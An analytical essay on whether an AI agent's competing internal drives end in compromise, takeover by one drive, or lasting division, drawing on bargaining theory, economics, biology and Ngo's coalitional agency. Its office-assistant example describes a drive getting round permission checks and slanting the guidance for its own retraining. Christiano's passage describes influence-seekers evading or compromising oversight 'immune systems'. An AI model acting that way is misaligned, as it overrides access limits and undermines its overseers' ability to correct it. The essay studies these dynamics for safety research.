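The discussion of chain-of-thought agents is about whether shard theory still holds for AI systems that write out their reasoning before they act. One participant thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they don't maximise anything consistently. He expects that, by default, greater intelligence and more reflection will turn such a system into a maximiser of "some goal or collection of goals that won a complex competition". If a collection of goals won, the result would be closer to compromise than to takeover by one drive. Another participant had long doubted that a patchwork of shards could last, because he expected a more agentic shard to take control. He then noticed that the theory's list of theses includes such a takeover, and asked whether the theory is meant to describe only an intermediate stage. Neither participant supports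 these predictions with evidence from the reasoning of actual models.

Written reasoning lets a drive work through a longer plan than the model could produce in a single step, which favours drives that plan, but it also exposes the plan to the agent's other drives. A comment on *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* similarly argues that shards in people can't hide complex computations, such as predictions of outcomes, from each other because these pass through consciousness. If the assistant writes that it should use the administrator's script to avoid questions about access, that sentence might set off the permission reflex. A planning drive would have a clear advantage only if it could keep its reasons out of the text, or phrase them so that they didn't trigger the other drives.

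### Influence-seekers and immune systems

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general version of the argument, without the idea of shards, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, try to expand their own influence. Christiano argues that they tend to succeed and can come to dominate a large system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". He thinks this applies both to reasoning inside a single computer and to an economy of many interacting agents. Whether training is likely to produce such patterns is a separate question.

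Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and argues that they depend on knowing more than the influence-seeker does. If designers give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. An influence-seeker that can outthink the immune system can avoid detection, and may compromise the immune system to expand its influence. In the assistant, a drive to respect permissions might review every plan before the assistant carries it out. But if it reviews only a summary shaped by the drive to finish tasks, the review provides little protection.

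The two exceptions in Christiano's claim leave a lot of room for other outcomes. If several drives seek influence and are about equally capable, each may stop the others from taking over, which gives them the same reasons to bargain as the two friends with the pizza. But a bargain between equally clever drives can still leave one with nearly all the influence if they differ in patience or in how well they predict events.

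### How patience shifts a bargain

Suppose two of the assistant's drives both plan well and agree on how to divide an hour of spare computing time each day. The drive to finish tasks has a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that it values a benefit tomorrow at 99% of the same benefit today. The drive to please has a discount factor of 0.95. Each has logarithmic utility, so doubling its time is worth the same to it whether it starts with one minute or twenty. If a is the share of the hour that goes to finishing tasks on day t, and b the share that goes to pleasing, a compromise with equal weights maximises the sum over all days of

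0.99ᵗ ln(a) + 0.95ᵗ ln(b), where a + b = 1.

On day t, a little extra time for finishing tasks adds to the total at a rate of 0.99ᵗ/a, and a little extra time for pleasing adds at a rate of 0.95ᵗ/b. These rates are equal at the best division, because otherwise moving some time from one drive to the other would raise the total. This gives a/b = (0.99/0.95)ᵗ. In general, each drive's share is proportional to its weight times its discount factor to the power t. After 100 days, 0.99ᵗ is about 0.366 and 0.95ᵗ about 0.0059, so the drive to please gets 0.0059/(0.366 + 0.0059), or about 1.6% of the hour, which is less than a minute.

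With equal weights, the impatient drive never gets more than half the hour. It would do better with a permanent even split, and a capable drive would presumably insist on terms at least that good. The last column of the table gives it five times the weight of the other drive.

| Day | Share of the drive to please, equal weights | Share with five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 77% |
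| 50 | 11% | 39% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

With five times the weight, the drive to please has the larger share until about day 39. On the day of the deal, both drives prefer these terms to a permanent even split. The impatient drive gives up distant time, which it hardly values, for more time now, and the patient drive gives up time now for more time later. Giving the impatient drive more weight delays the patient drive's takeover but does not prevent it.

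In this model, the assistant maximises the same compromise utility function from day 0 to day 200, and no drive seizes control. But by day 200 one goal explains almost everything the assistant does with the hour, so an observer who arrived then would reasonably conclude that one drive had captured it.

Economists have long known a version of this result. Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Mitra and Sorger (2013) trace what later economists proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. Ramsey's argument covered only economies in which nothing changes over time. In 1980, Robert Becker added the assumption that households cannot borrow, and showed that there is then only one unchanging equilibrium, in which the most patient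 household owns all the capital and every other household lives on its wages.

It is harder to establish whether an economy reaches that equilibrium. Mitra and Sorger proved that it does when time is continuous, and that the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards. When households instead decide once per period, wealth can cycle or even behave chaotically, and in one example the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. AI systems act in separate steps, so they are closer to this second case. But the cycles arise from changes in wages and interest rates, and the assistant's fixed hour has neither.

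### How better predictions shift a bargain

Differences in belief can shift the weights themselves through bets like the one John and David could make on pepperoni offers. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when two parties build a machine to act for both of them and settle every worthwhile bet of this kind in advance.

His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the colour wouldn't follow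 this second policy. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds of the total, it would always cut the cake in half. If her weight were higher, it would always give her the whole cake.

Critch proved that an efficient policy has to change the weights as observations come in. Each party's weight becomes its starting weight multiplied by the probability it had assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions. When the robot sees red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she now has nine times his weight and gets the cake.

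Suppose the office assistant's drive to respect permissions puts the chance that staff answer an access request within the hour at 0.8, while its drive to finish tasks puts it at 0.5. If the two drives start with equal weights and staff answer within the hour ten months in a row, the ratio of the weights becomes (0.8/0.5)¹⁰ = 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1 in favour of respecting permissions. So the drive that gains control need not be dangerous or have sought control.

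The rule penalises overconfidence heavily. If staff answer within the hour in only six of the ten months, the 0.8 forecast correctly leaned towards yes but was badly wrong four times. The drive that forecast 0.5 then has about 2.3 times the weight of the other. If the same pattern continues for 100 months, its advantage grows to about 4,700 to 1.

Critch gives two interpretations of the shift. One is that the machine is simply settling bets. The other is that each drive's goals and beliefs form a single package, so evidence for the beliefs also counts as evidence for the goals. He suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like this, the shift might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. A person might therefore experience one drive's takeover as learning what matters.

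If both parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability and their weights never change. Among drives that share one memory inside a single agent, the shift would therefore be slow or absent. It would be larger if each drive had learned to predict from a different set of situations. For example, a drive that formed in cases where people discovered security breaches might expect discovery every time. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule and studied it in a simple environment, so the support for this kind of drift is still mostly mathematical.

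A patient drive can still lose to one that predicts better. Combining the two formulas, a drive's share is proportional to its starting weight, times its discount factor to the power t, times the probability it gave to events so far. If the patient drive has a daily discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient drive has 0.95, patience gives the first an advantage of ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041 a day. Suppose some event happens on 80% of days, and the impatient drive assigns it that probability while the patient drive assigns it 65%. The impatient drive's better forecasts then give it an advantage of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35), or about 0.054 a day, so it wins in the long run. If the patient drive's estimate were 70%, that advantage would be only 0.026 a day, and the patient drive would win.

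Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a general result of this kind for consumers in an efficient economy. Whether each consumer survives in the long run depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs. Other things equal, markets favour consumers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs didn't rule out the truth. Blume and Easley showed in a later paper that their conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

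### What could stop the drift

A patient or accurate drive doesn't necessarily want power. A drive might want as much influence as possible, but only over the next week, and it would then trade away its later influence for little in return. A patient drive might want only that the company's archive survive for 50 years, and need almost no influence to secure that. In the model, the patient drive ends up with everything because its utility is logarithmic, so more time always adds some utility. If the drive to finish tasks had no use for more than 36 minutes of the hour, it would stop trading for time at that point, and the drive to please would keep the other 24 minutes indefinitely. Ramsey assumed that people could reach maximum satisfaction on a finite income, which is why his thrifty class can contain many families.

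The models also assume that drives can trade influence freely, including influence they will have only in the future. This matters because, under Becker's rule against borrowing, impatient households can't sell their future work, so they always keep their wages. Mitra and Sorger contrast this with Truman Bewley's 1982 result for an economy without the rule, where all but the most patient households consume nothing after a finite time. A drive that responds to a trigger has something like a wage. If the permission reflex acts on every "access denied" error, and no deal can switch it off, it keeps its influence in those cases however impatient it is. To take that influence away, a planning drive would have to prevent the errors.

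Other changes to the rules of trade also keep everyone in the economy. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) points to two variants of Ramsey's model in which the most patient household does not end up with everything. In Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey's version, people can become less patient as they consume more. In Pierre-Daniel Sarte's, richer households pay higher tax rates. In an agent, the equivalent would be a drive whose concern for the future fades as it gains influence, or an internal rule that makes each further gain harder. Blume and Easley found that when people can't trade on every possible event, markets may no longer favour accurate traders, and traders' tastes can affect who survives.

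Even when drives can trade freely, influence shifts to the patient drive only if the original deal holds. On day 100, the drive to please still values the next day at 95% of the present one, and it would like to renegotiate. If the drives made a new deal each day on the original terms, their shares would stay at their day 0 values. An agent that maximises one fixed compromise utility function does not renegotiate, because it keeps counting time from the date of the deal. So the more completely the drives merge, the more certain the shift becomes. In a looser arrangement, the impatient drive could ask for new terms, but by day 100 the patient drive may have enough influence to refuse.

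Drives that are losing influence might also act together while they still have a majority. Suppose the patient drive starts with 10% of the influence, and several impatient drives share the other 90%. With the same discount factors as before, the patient drive passes 50% after about 53 days. The others could foresee this in time to stop it. But an impatient drive values a loss 53 days away at less than 7% of the same loss today, so it has little reason to resist. It would have a much stronger reason to resist a sudden, violent takeover, which threatens what it holds now, so a gradual, voluntary takeover is harder to stop.

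Resistance can also make an AI less useful. Kwa considers an AI governed by a vote between shards pursuing some alien goal and shards that refuse to act against humans. As the AI searches through plans more powerfully, a shrinking proportion of them will pass the vote. If the refusing shards have enough votes to keep the AI safe, it may end up doing nothing useful, which would tempt its developers to weaken those shards.

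Many drives don't plan, and the two arguments for capture treat them differently. The models of patience and prediction don't cover reflexes, because a reflex can't trade away its influence or make a bet. The argument that a planner outmanoeuvres reflexes needs at least one drive that can plan about its own future influence, and an agent made up entirely of habits may have none. A planning drive can easily avoid triggering reflexes, but it can't bargain with them or persuade them. It can route work around the permission reflex for years, and one unexpected error message can still trigger the reflex and stop the assistant in the middle of a job.

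## Third prediction: the drives stay divided

The permission reflex keeps its influence because the planning drive can't affect it, and no rule governs when it acts. An agent made up of such drives is divided in a disorganized way. In an organized division, the drives also keep separate influence, but under agreed rules. For example, one of the assistant's drives decides about accounts and another about methods.

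There is little reason to expect disorganized division in much more capable agents, however erratic present language models may be, because it wastes opportunities and gives any drive that learns to plan a chance to take over. Lasting division is more plausible if it is organized, so that the drives keep their own goals but still avoid most of the waste.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, has developed this case furthest. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) responds to his own earlier argument that AI systems will systematize their goals as they become more intelligent. On that view, they replace many particular aims with fewer, more general ones until they have a single goal. AI safety researchers call the result a squiggle-maximizer, an agent that fills the universe with some shape that means nothing to humans.

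An agent usually has a reason to protect its goals from this process, because it won't want a goal back after giving it up. But its concepts change as it learns, which makes perfect protection impractical. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to reach heaven, and who then becomes clever enough to conclude that souls and heaven don't exist. He could drop the goal, or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while he is alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to base his decisions on what would be best if God existed.

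Ngo thinks bargaining among an agent's goals determines how far the agent protects them and how far it systematizes them. He assumes, first, that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests, including survival. Second, he assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of systematizing its other goals, and that this goal has to bargain with the rest. Third, he assumes that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

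Ngo discusses an objection to each assumption. The first is a stretch because researchers still dispute whether whole AI systems understand their own situation, let alone parts of them. He finds this plausible for parts as large as a worldview and less plausible for smaller ones, which would exclude simple shards. The second assumption fails if training changes an AI in ways it can't affect. Ngo replies that future systems may choose or write their own training data, steer how they explore and think during training, or persuade the people in charge. The third assumption has a gap because nothing obvious inside an agent enforces agreements between its parts, yet the whole account depends on later versions of the agent keeping them.

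If the assumptions hold, even a simple goal can last. It can secure a share of influence before competing goals become sophisticated, as Ngo thinks his own childhood goals did. Satisfying an old goal also takes a smaller share of a person's resources as those resources grow. If keeping a childhood promise takes two hours a month, it uses a fifth of the free time of someone with ten spare hours, but only 2% for someone whose assistants and savings have freed up a hundred. The early goal is still fully met, but it influences a much smaller part of what the person does. Ngo's argument applies better to modest early goals than to ambitious ones.

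Ngo treats the squiggle-maximizer as a limiting case. If the systematizing goal had arbitrarily strong bargaining power, it would win every dispute and be the only goal left. With any less power, it has to concede something to the other drives. Ngo expects intelligence to help those other drives, because smarter drives can find more deals that benefit everyone. But that is also the main premise of the argument for compromise, so Ngo needs a reason why the drives would not merge.

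### Dividing a cake

His reason, which he set out in 2025, is an example about a cake. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and twice as much cake is worth exactly twice as much to each of them. They plan to form a single agent whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. If Alice's weight is w and her share of the cake is a, the agent maximises

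w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a).

With w = 0.6 this equals 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest when Alice gets the whole cake. With w = 0.4, Bob gets it all. With w = 0.5 the total is 0.5 for every division, so the agent is indifferent between them, and a passer-by could persuade it to move Bob's entire share to Alice by offering it a crumb. No weight makes the agent insist on an equal split.

An agent that tries to settle the conflict with a fair coin toss for the whole cake breaks the independence axiom if it prefers the toss to either result. Suppose the pair thinks Bob getting the cake is at least as good as Alice getting it. Independence then implies that replacing "Alice gets it" with "Bob gets it" in the toss can't make the toss worse. After the replacement Bob gets the cake for certain, so this must be at least as good as the original toss, which contradicts the pair's preference for the toss.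 The same argument works with the names reversed.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies theories of agency, concludes that the independence axiom is at fault. He argues that rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness through an earlier agreement, or even a hypothetical one. Independence requires an agent to judge each result without regard to what else might have happened. What else might have happened matters to Alice and Bob because Bob accepted the risk of getting nothing in exchange for an equal chance of getting everything. One rule that behaves as Garrabrant suggests maximises the product of their expected shares instead of the sum. Giving either of them the whole cake scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The pair must apply the rule from the standpoint of the original agreement, because otherwise it would favour a second toss over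 giving Alice the cake as soon as she won.

The example depends heavily on linear utility. In Critch's version, the second half of the cake is worth less than the first, so an agent with equal weights cuts the cake in half. Even with linear utility, indifference can be useful. One reader pointed out that such an agent could give all the cake to whoever's cake is quicker to bake. Suppose an hour of baking makes either three cakes for Alice or two for Bob in half of all months, and either two for Alice or three for Bob in the other half. Splitting every hour evenly gives each of them an average of 1.25 cakes an hour, while always baking the quicker kind gives each an average of 1.5.

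The pair could also toss the coin before merging, to decide whose utility function the new agent will have. The merged agent would then satisfy every axiom, much as the two friends in the pizza example settled their contract with a toss when they signed. Ngo replies that whoever loses the toss has every reason to back out. He adds that each side would gain by misstating its costs during the bargaining, and that an ally of Alice could later offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her. These weaknesses are real, but they come from dishonesty and broken promises, so the example shows that merging is fragile, not that it is irrational.

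### Rules that drives have a reason to follow

Ngo therefore expects drives to bargain more over how to make decisions than over the decisions themselves. Real agents can't list every situation that a deal about outcomes would have to cover, but a rule can cover a situation nobody foresaw. If the office assistant gains a tool that records meetings, the drives may never have discussed recordings, but a rule that lets the permission drive make all decisions about access would still apply.

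The rules most likely to last are incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by following them honestly. In cut-and-choose, for example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob picks a piece. If she cuts it into two pieces that she values equally, each gets at least half by their own standards, and neither has to reveal any utilities. The rule favours a well-informed cutter, though. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob values only chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets 74.5% of the cake. Similarly, a drive that understood its rivals well would probably do better under most fair-looking rules.

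Divided remits are simpler still, since each drive alone controls one type of decision, but they prevent trade. Suppose a harmless exception to the permission rules would give the drive to finish tasks 10 and take 1 from the permission drive, while a slower but more transparent method would do the reverse. If each drive decides its own matters selfishly, neither change happens. If they trade, each ends up 9 better off. The drives therefore have a standing reason to make exceptions to their own boundaries, and enough exceptions would turn the arrangement into a compromise.

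For values, Ngo favours the random ballot, which the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each drive votes, and one ballot drawn at random decides. A vote matters only when it is drawn, so without side deals a drive does best to name its real favourite. Suppose two drives hold half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's at 0, and a third option at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 5. If both switch to the third option, each gets 7. But if one then switches back while the other doesn't, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. Both drives therefore gain from compromise, but each can gain more by breaking it. Drives also have reason to start with extreme demands that they can trade for concessions.

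Ngo's fuller design combines several such rules. The drives would make predictions by betting in a market, choose plans by auction, and choose values by voting. In the auction, a drive would bid for the right to carry out its plan and collect the resulting reward, so it would have no reason to bid more than it expected to earn. Ngo thinks Critch's result suggests that bargaining drives would tend to adopt something like the prediction market. However, Critch's rule shifts weight towards the better forecaster, so a market among drives would keep them divided only if success in forecasting didn't also bring more votes on values.

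Consulting every drive on every decision causes another problem. The economist Robin Hanson describes how organizations decay as the boundaries between their parts break down, and Ngo concedes that a coalition encourages this. He suggests setting clearer boundaries or occasionally reorganizing the drives, but a drive has little reason to trust a reorganization imposed from above. One reader suspects instead that drives shut out of a decision will look for ways around the boundary, while drives with a say can negotiate.

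### When joining benefits every drive

A coalition is more likely to last if each member is better off inside it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lee, Kondor and Ngo work out when every member can be better off. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a sentence. An outcome's utility for the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They choose this measure because language models are trained to raise the log-probability of the text they learn from.

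Logarithmic pooling combines agents by raising each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own.

Here is a case with two equally weighted drives and three things the assistant might do.

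| | Ask for access | Use the password | Send reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to finish tasks | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Drive to please | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Plain average | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Acting alone, each drive has an expected utility of −0.375. Under the logarithmic pool, this rises to −0.360 for both, because multiplying their probabilities makes options that either drive dislikes less likely and the option that both prefer more likely. Under the plain average, it falls to −0.417.

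Lee and colleagues prove that plain averaging cannot benefit some members without hurting others. An average of several sets of probabilities is at least as spread out as its members are on average. For every member to gain, the average would have to be no more spread out than any of them, which is impossible unless they are identical. Averaging is also equivalent to letting one randomly chosen member decide everything.

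With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also cannot benefit every drive. If one drive asks for access 90% of the time and the other 60%, an equal pool asks 79% of the time. The second drive gains because it too prefers asking, while the first loses. Any other positive weights would also give a figure between 60% and 90%, with the same result. With three or more outcomes, some groups can pool so that every member gains, but for other groups no set of weights achieves this. No agent gains by joining a group whose pool gives every outcome equal probability. A drive can also benefit from a coalition while one of its own parts loses, much as a person might gain from a job that leaves their wish for sleep unsatisfied.

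These results support Ngo's view less than they seem to. A logarithmic pool's utility function is a single weighted sum, so the pool looks more like a compromise than a lasting division. The paper also proves that any set of probabilities can be broken down into any number of different members, so finding such a breakdown in a neural network would not show that the network has separate drives. Lee and colleagues caution that the members in their model need not match any identifiable circuit.

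Another of their theorems bears more directly on whether division can last. People who work with language models have reported that after training towards a friendly character, the opposite character can become easier to bring out. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. In the model, if training raises the weight of a friendly member while keeping the pool's overall behaviour close to what it was, and no other friendly member loses weight, then some opposing member must gain weight. Strengthening one drive can therefore strengthen its rival. Lee and colleagues argue that developers would do better to bring out the hostile character deliberately and then suppress it, though they show this only for small changes in an idealized model.

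### Learners with several selves

Simulations give some evidence that dividing an agent can improve its performance. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, placed learners in a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. Each learner had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. It could see only the nine squares around it and learned over a single lifetime of 30,000 steps.

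One design used a single neural network whose reward combined all four needs. The other used four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need, and had a similar total number of adjustable settings (about 1.1 million). Each network scored every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total. If the food network rated north at 5 and south at 1, and the water network rated north at 2 and south at 4, north would win 7 to 5.

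The single network did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start, which reinforcement learners normally need to discover what works. The divided agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one network moves the agent to meet its own need, the move also serves as exploration for the others, because it takes the agent to places they would not have chosen. Halfway through training, the researchers also fixed one internal level at 20, far outside the range the agents had trained on. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, whereas the divided agent kept them steady.

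The comparison was reasonably fair to the single network, since the researchers tuned the shared settings to suit it. The same group's later paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports similar advantages in a range of environments. It also reports that the divided agent coped better as the number of needs grew. A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describes the divided agent's subagents as competing when the agent selects an action.

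The networks in the 2022 paper can't bargain, bluff or plan against one another, and a fixed sum of their scores settles every conflict. The division was also built in, so the experiments don't show that training would produce it or keep it in place. The experiments do weaken one argument for a merged agent, because learning about each need separately was more efficient in these environments than learning from one combined reward.

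### Genes that hold each other back

Genes are a natural example of parts with partly separate interests in one body. Most genes reach the next generation only if the organism reproduces. A selfish genetic element gains an advantage at the organism's expense, for instance by causing it to have too many daughters. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that the remaining genes act like a parliament. The distortion harms all of them, and because they far outnumber the selfish element, a gene that suppresses it is likely to arise and spread.

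*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations. In the basic model, a selfish gene distorts some trait, which raises the proportion of a carrier's offspring that inherit the gene from 1/2 to (1 + t)/2 but reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c. The gene spreads if c is less than t(1 − c). With t = 0.4 and c = 0.2, for example, it spreads because 0.2 is less than 0.32. A gene that suppresses the selfish one also reduces the organism's number of offspring, and it spreads whenever that reduction is less than c.

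Small distortions therefore survive, because suppressing them reduces fitness more than tolerating them does, while large ones disappear. Natural selection also tends to strengthen a selfish gene until it crosses the threshold and is suppressed. The average distortion over time depends mostly on how many genes benefit. If distorting and suppressing genes arise at equal rates, the average is roughly the size of the distortion times θ/(1 − θ), where θ is the share of the genome that benefits. Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.04 for genes that would benefit from an excess of daughters in human females. A distortion of 0.6 would then average about 0.025.

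This gives some support to the idea that a majority of parts can prevent a takeover without any central authority. But genes have no foresight, whereas a planning drive that understood the threshold could stay just below it, or grow while working to make suppression harder. The parliament also preserves an organism that behaves as if it had one goal, its own reproductive success, which looks more like compromise than lasting division. A better biological example of division may be a conflict that the parliament fails to resolve. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have neither disappeared nor spread to every member of a species, and may have kept a stable frequency for hundreds of thousands of years.

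### Conflict within a person

People seem to be the clearest example of capable agents whose drives stay divided. The psychiatrist George Ainslie spent decades studying why, and gave his fullest account for general readers in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He argued that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's value is roughly its size divided by (1 + a constant × the delay). This makes imminent rewards seem very valuable.

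Suppose a man values an evening of late television at 50 and feeling rested the next day at 80, and the constant is 1 per day. In the evening, television is worth 50 to him and rest only 80/2 = 40, so he stays up. One day earlier, television is worth 50/2 = 25 and rest 80/3, or about 26.7, so he plans to go to bed early. He makes this plan for every evening and abandons it each time. A person who discounted by a constant proportion per day would never reverse like this.

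Ainslie calls the competing motives interests. The interest in rest can sometimes act before the temptation appears. In a 1974 experiment, he let pigeons peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more, and nearly all of them pecked. When he offered an earlier key that kept the tempting one from appearing, three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. But acting early doesn't remove the interest in television, which returns at full strength every night. The man's present and future selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if both keep cheating.

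A personal rule can stop the man from staying up to watch television. If he believes that tonight's choice sets a precedent for the next four nights, he is choosing between two series of five rewards. By the same formula, the five evenings of television are worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 + 10 = 114.2, and the five rested days are worth 40 + 26.7 + 20 + 16 + 13.3 = 116, so he goes to bed. The margin is small, and his choice depends on believing that tonight affects the later nights. If he persuades himself that his birthday is an exception, he will stay up and still expect to keep the rule tomorrow. The two interests therefore coexist under rules that hold most of the time but occasionally fail.

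Ainslie's account is relevant to capable agents because it explains lasting conflict without assuming that anyone is stupid. But the conflict comes from the shape of the discount curve, and engineers usually give reinforcement learners a constant discount rate, as Dulberg and colleagues did. An AI might still pick up human conflicts by learning from human writing and behaviour. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that if training also strongly favoured systems that optimize, such an AI might acquire several modules that each pursue long-term goals.

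People also differ in how they handle their inner divisions. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, says in *Hierarchical Agency* that some people seem to live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. He aims instead for an arrangement in which his desires can trust the whole. He argues that no good mathematical theory yet describes agents made up of agents, so it is hard to predict which arrangement will last in a given mind.

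### Drawing lots for a leader

One critic of Ngo accepts that an agent may usefully contain subagents, but thinks further optimization will turn most of them into parts of a machine with one purpose. He points out that a simple chess program needs no coalition of subagents to search for good moves and evaluate them with one fixed function. He also argues that the strongest machine learning systems don't look like coalitions.

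Ngo agrees that coalitions and single maximizers become alike as planning approaches perfection. The chess program Stockfish calculates so many lines of play that it can do without ordinary chess intuition. In the messier real world, he thinks, a planning subagent benefits from another that can't follow its clever plan but recognises it as the kind that usually fails. He expects this to remain true for AI systems well beyond human ability. This prediction is narrower than permanent division, because it stops holding once a system can plan about the world as well as Stockfish plans at chess.

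The critic's strongest objection is that a coalition is unstable even before then. The drives could draw lots for a leader, and the winner would run the agent as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Ngo replies that this would waste a great deal. In Critch's version of the cake, a lottery for the whole cake gives each side an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 = 15, while cutting it in half gives each 20. Ngo's reply doesn't work for his own version, where utility rises linearly and a lottery is as good as an even split. But most conflicts between drives probably involve several goods and some diminishing returns, so drawing lots would usually be worse for the drives than sharing.

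The wastefulness of lotteries doesn't prove that the drives will stay divided. Another reader observed that when two agents merge efficiently, the result is an expected utility maximizer, and a coin toss is needed only where the best available deals lie along a straight line. Drives clever enough to refuse a lottery may therefore be clever enough to agree on a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo's point about efficiency supports compromise at least as much as it supports lasting division. His stronger argument, that drives can't foresee every situation or check each other's claims, applies to both weighted sums and lotteries.

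Ngo also compares the coalition to a democracy. He grants that countries often become dictatorships, but says that those that do tend to lose ground to those that don't. The comparison holds only if something outside the agent replaces the failures. Countries compete with one another, but a single AI system in which one drive had taken control would lose ground only if its developers or users noticed and preferred a different system. A third reader also doubts the historical claim, and expects democracies to lose their advantage once machines can do most human work. If Ngo is right about countries, his comparison shows at most that coalitions will keep reappearing across many agents, though any one of them may still collapse.

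Something must also enforce the result of the draw. Once it is over, the losing drives have nothing to gain from the deal and still have their earlier abilities. Unless the winner can quickly weaken or rewrite them, they will sabotage its plans or demand a new draw. In an agent that can't change its own drives, drawing lots would probably lead back to bargaining.

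## What reflection and self-modification do to the balance

Many agents can change their own drives, at least a little, and this ability could determine how their conflicts end. Suppose that every quarter the developers ask the office assistant to read its logs and write the guidance they will use to train its next version. The logs show that it refused to borrow passwords in 98 of 100 cases and gave in twice, both times after a desperate message from the manager.

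The assistant might move towards a compromise by replacing the old rules with a principle that explains both the refusals and the exceptions, such as serving the company's long-term interests. The drive to finish tasks might instead slant the guidance so that the next version treats access errors as obstacles to work around, which would be a step towards takeover by that drive. Or each drive might lead the assistant to add a clause protecting that drive's influence, leaving the next version as divided as this one. Theorists have made a serious case for each of these results.

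### Building general goals out of specific ones

Ngo calls the search for a unifying principle value systematization. In *Value systematization* (2023), he defines it as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares it to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a new theory has to fit the data, a new value has to fit the values the agent already holds. Ngo calls this constraint conservatism, and thinks agents trade it off against simplicity.

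His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and replace them with one value that covers most of them. As a result, they have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it is useful, and start lying whenever a lie would help. Systematization can therefore leave a drive with almost no influence, even though no competing drive was directed at removing it.

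Drives that don't fit the new principle are also at risk. Ngo describes a complementary process, value concretization, in which values become narrower or disappear. Suppose an agent has ten equally complex values. Dropping one would simplify the set by a tenth. But if the agent first merged nine of them into one value as complex as each was before, dropping the tenth would simplify the set by half. A permission drive that didn't fit under "serve the company's long-term interests" would be like that tenth value.

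Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, worked out a more mechanical version in *Value Formation* (2022). His agent starts with many simple rules that link some feature of the world to an action, each with its own strength, and later acquires a general-purpose planner. The planner can't read the rules directly and has access only to the urges they produce, so it has to study them by noting when each rule acts and by imagining situations to see which rules respond. From this it infers the goal that each rule serves.

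The planner then looks further along the chain of cause and effect for something that several of its goals control. In Ruthenis's example, a man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows works out that what he really values is status. He will now trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. The assistant might infer that stopping at access errors and asking before it deletes files both keep the company's data safe. It would then have no reason to ask for access when asking did not help protect the data.

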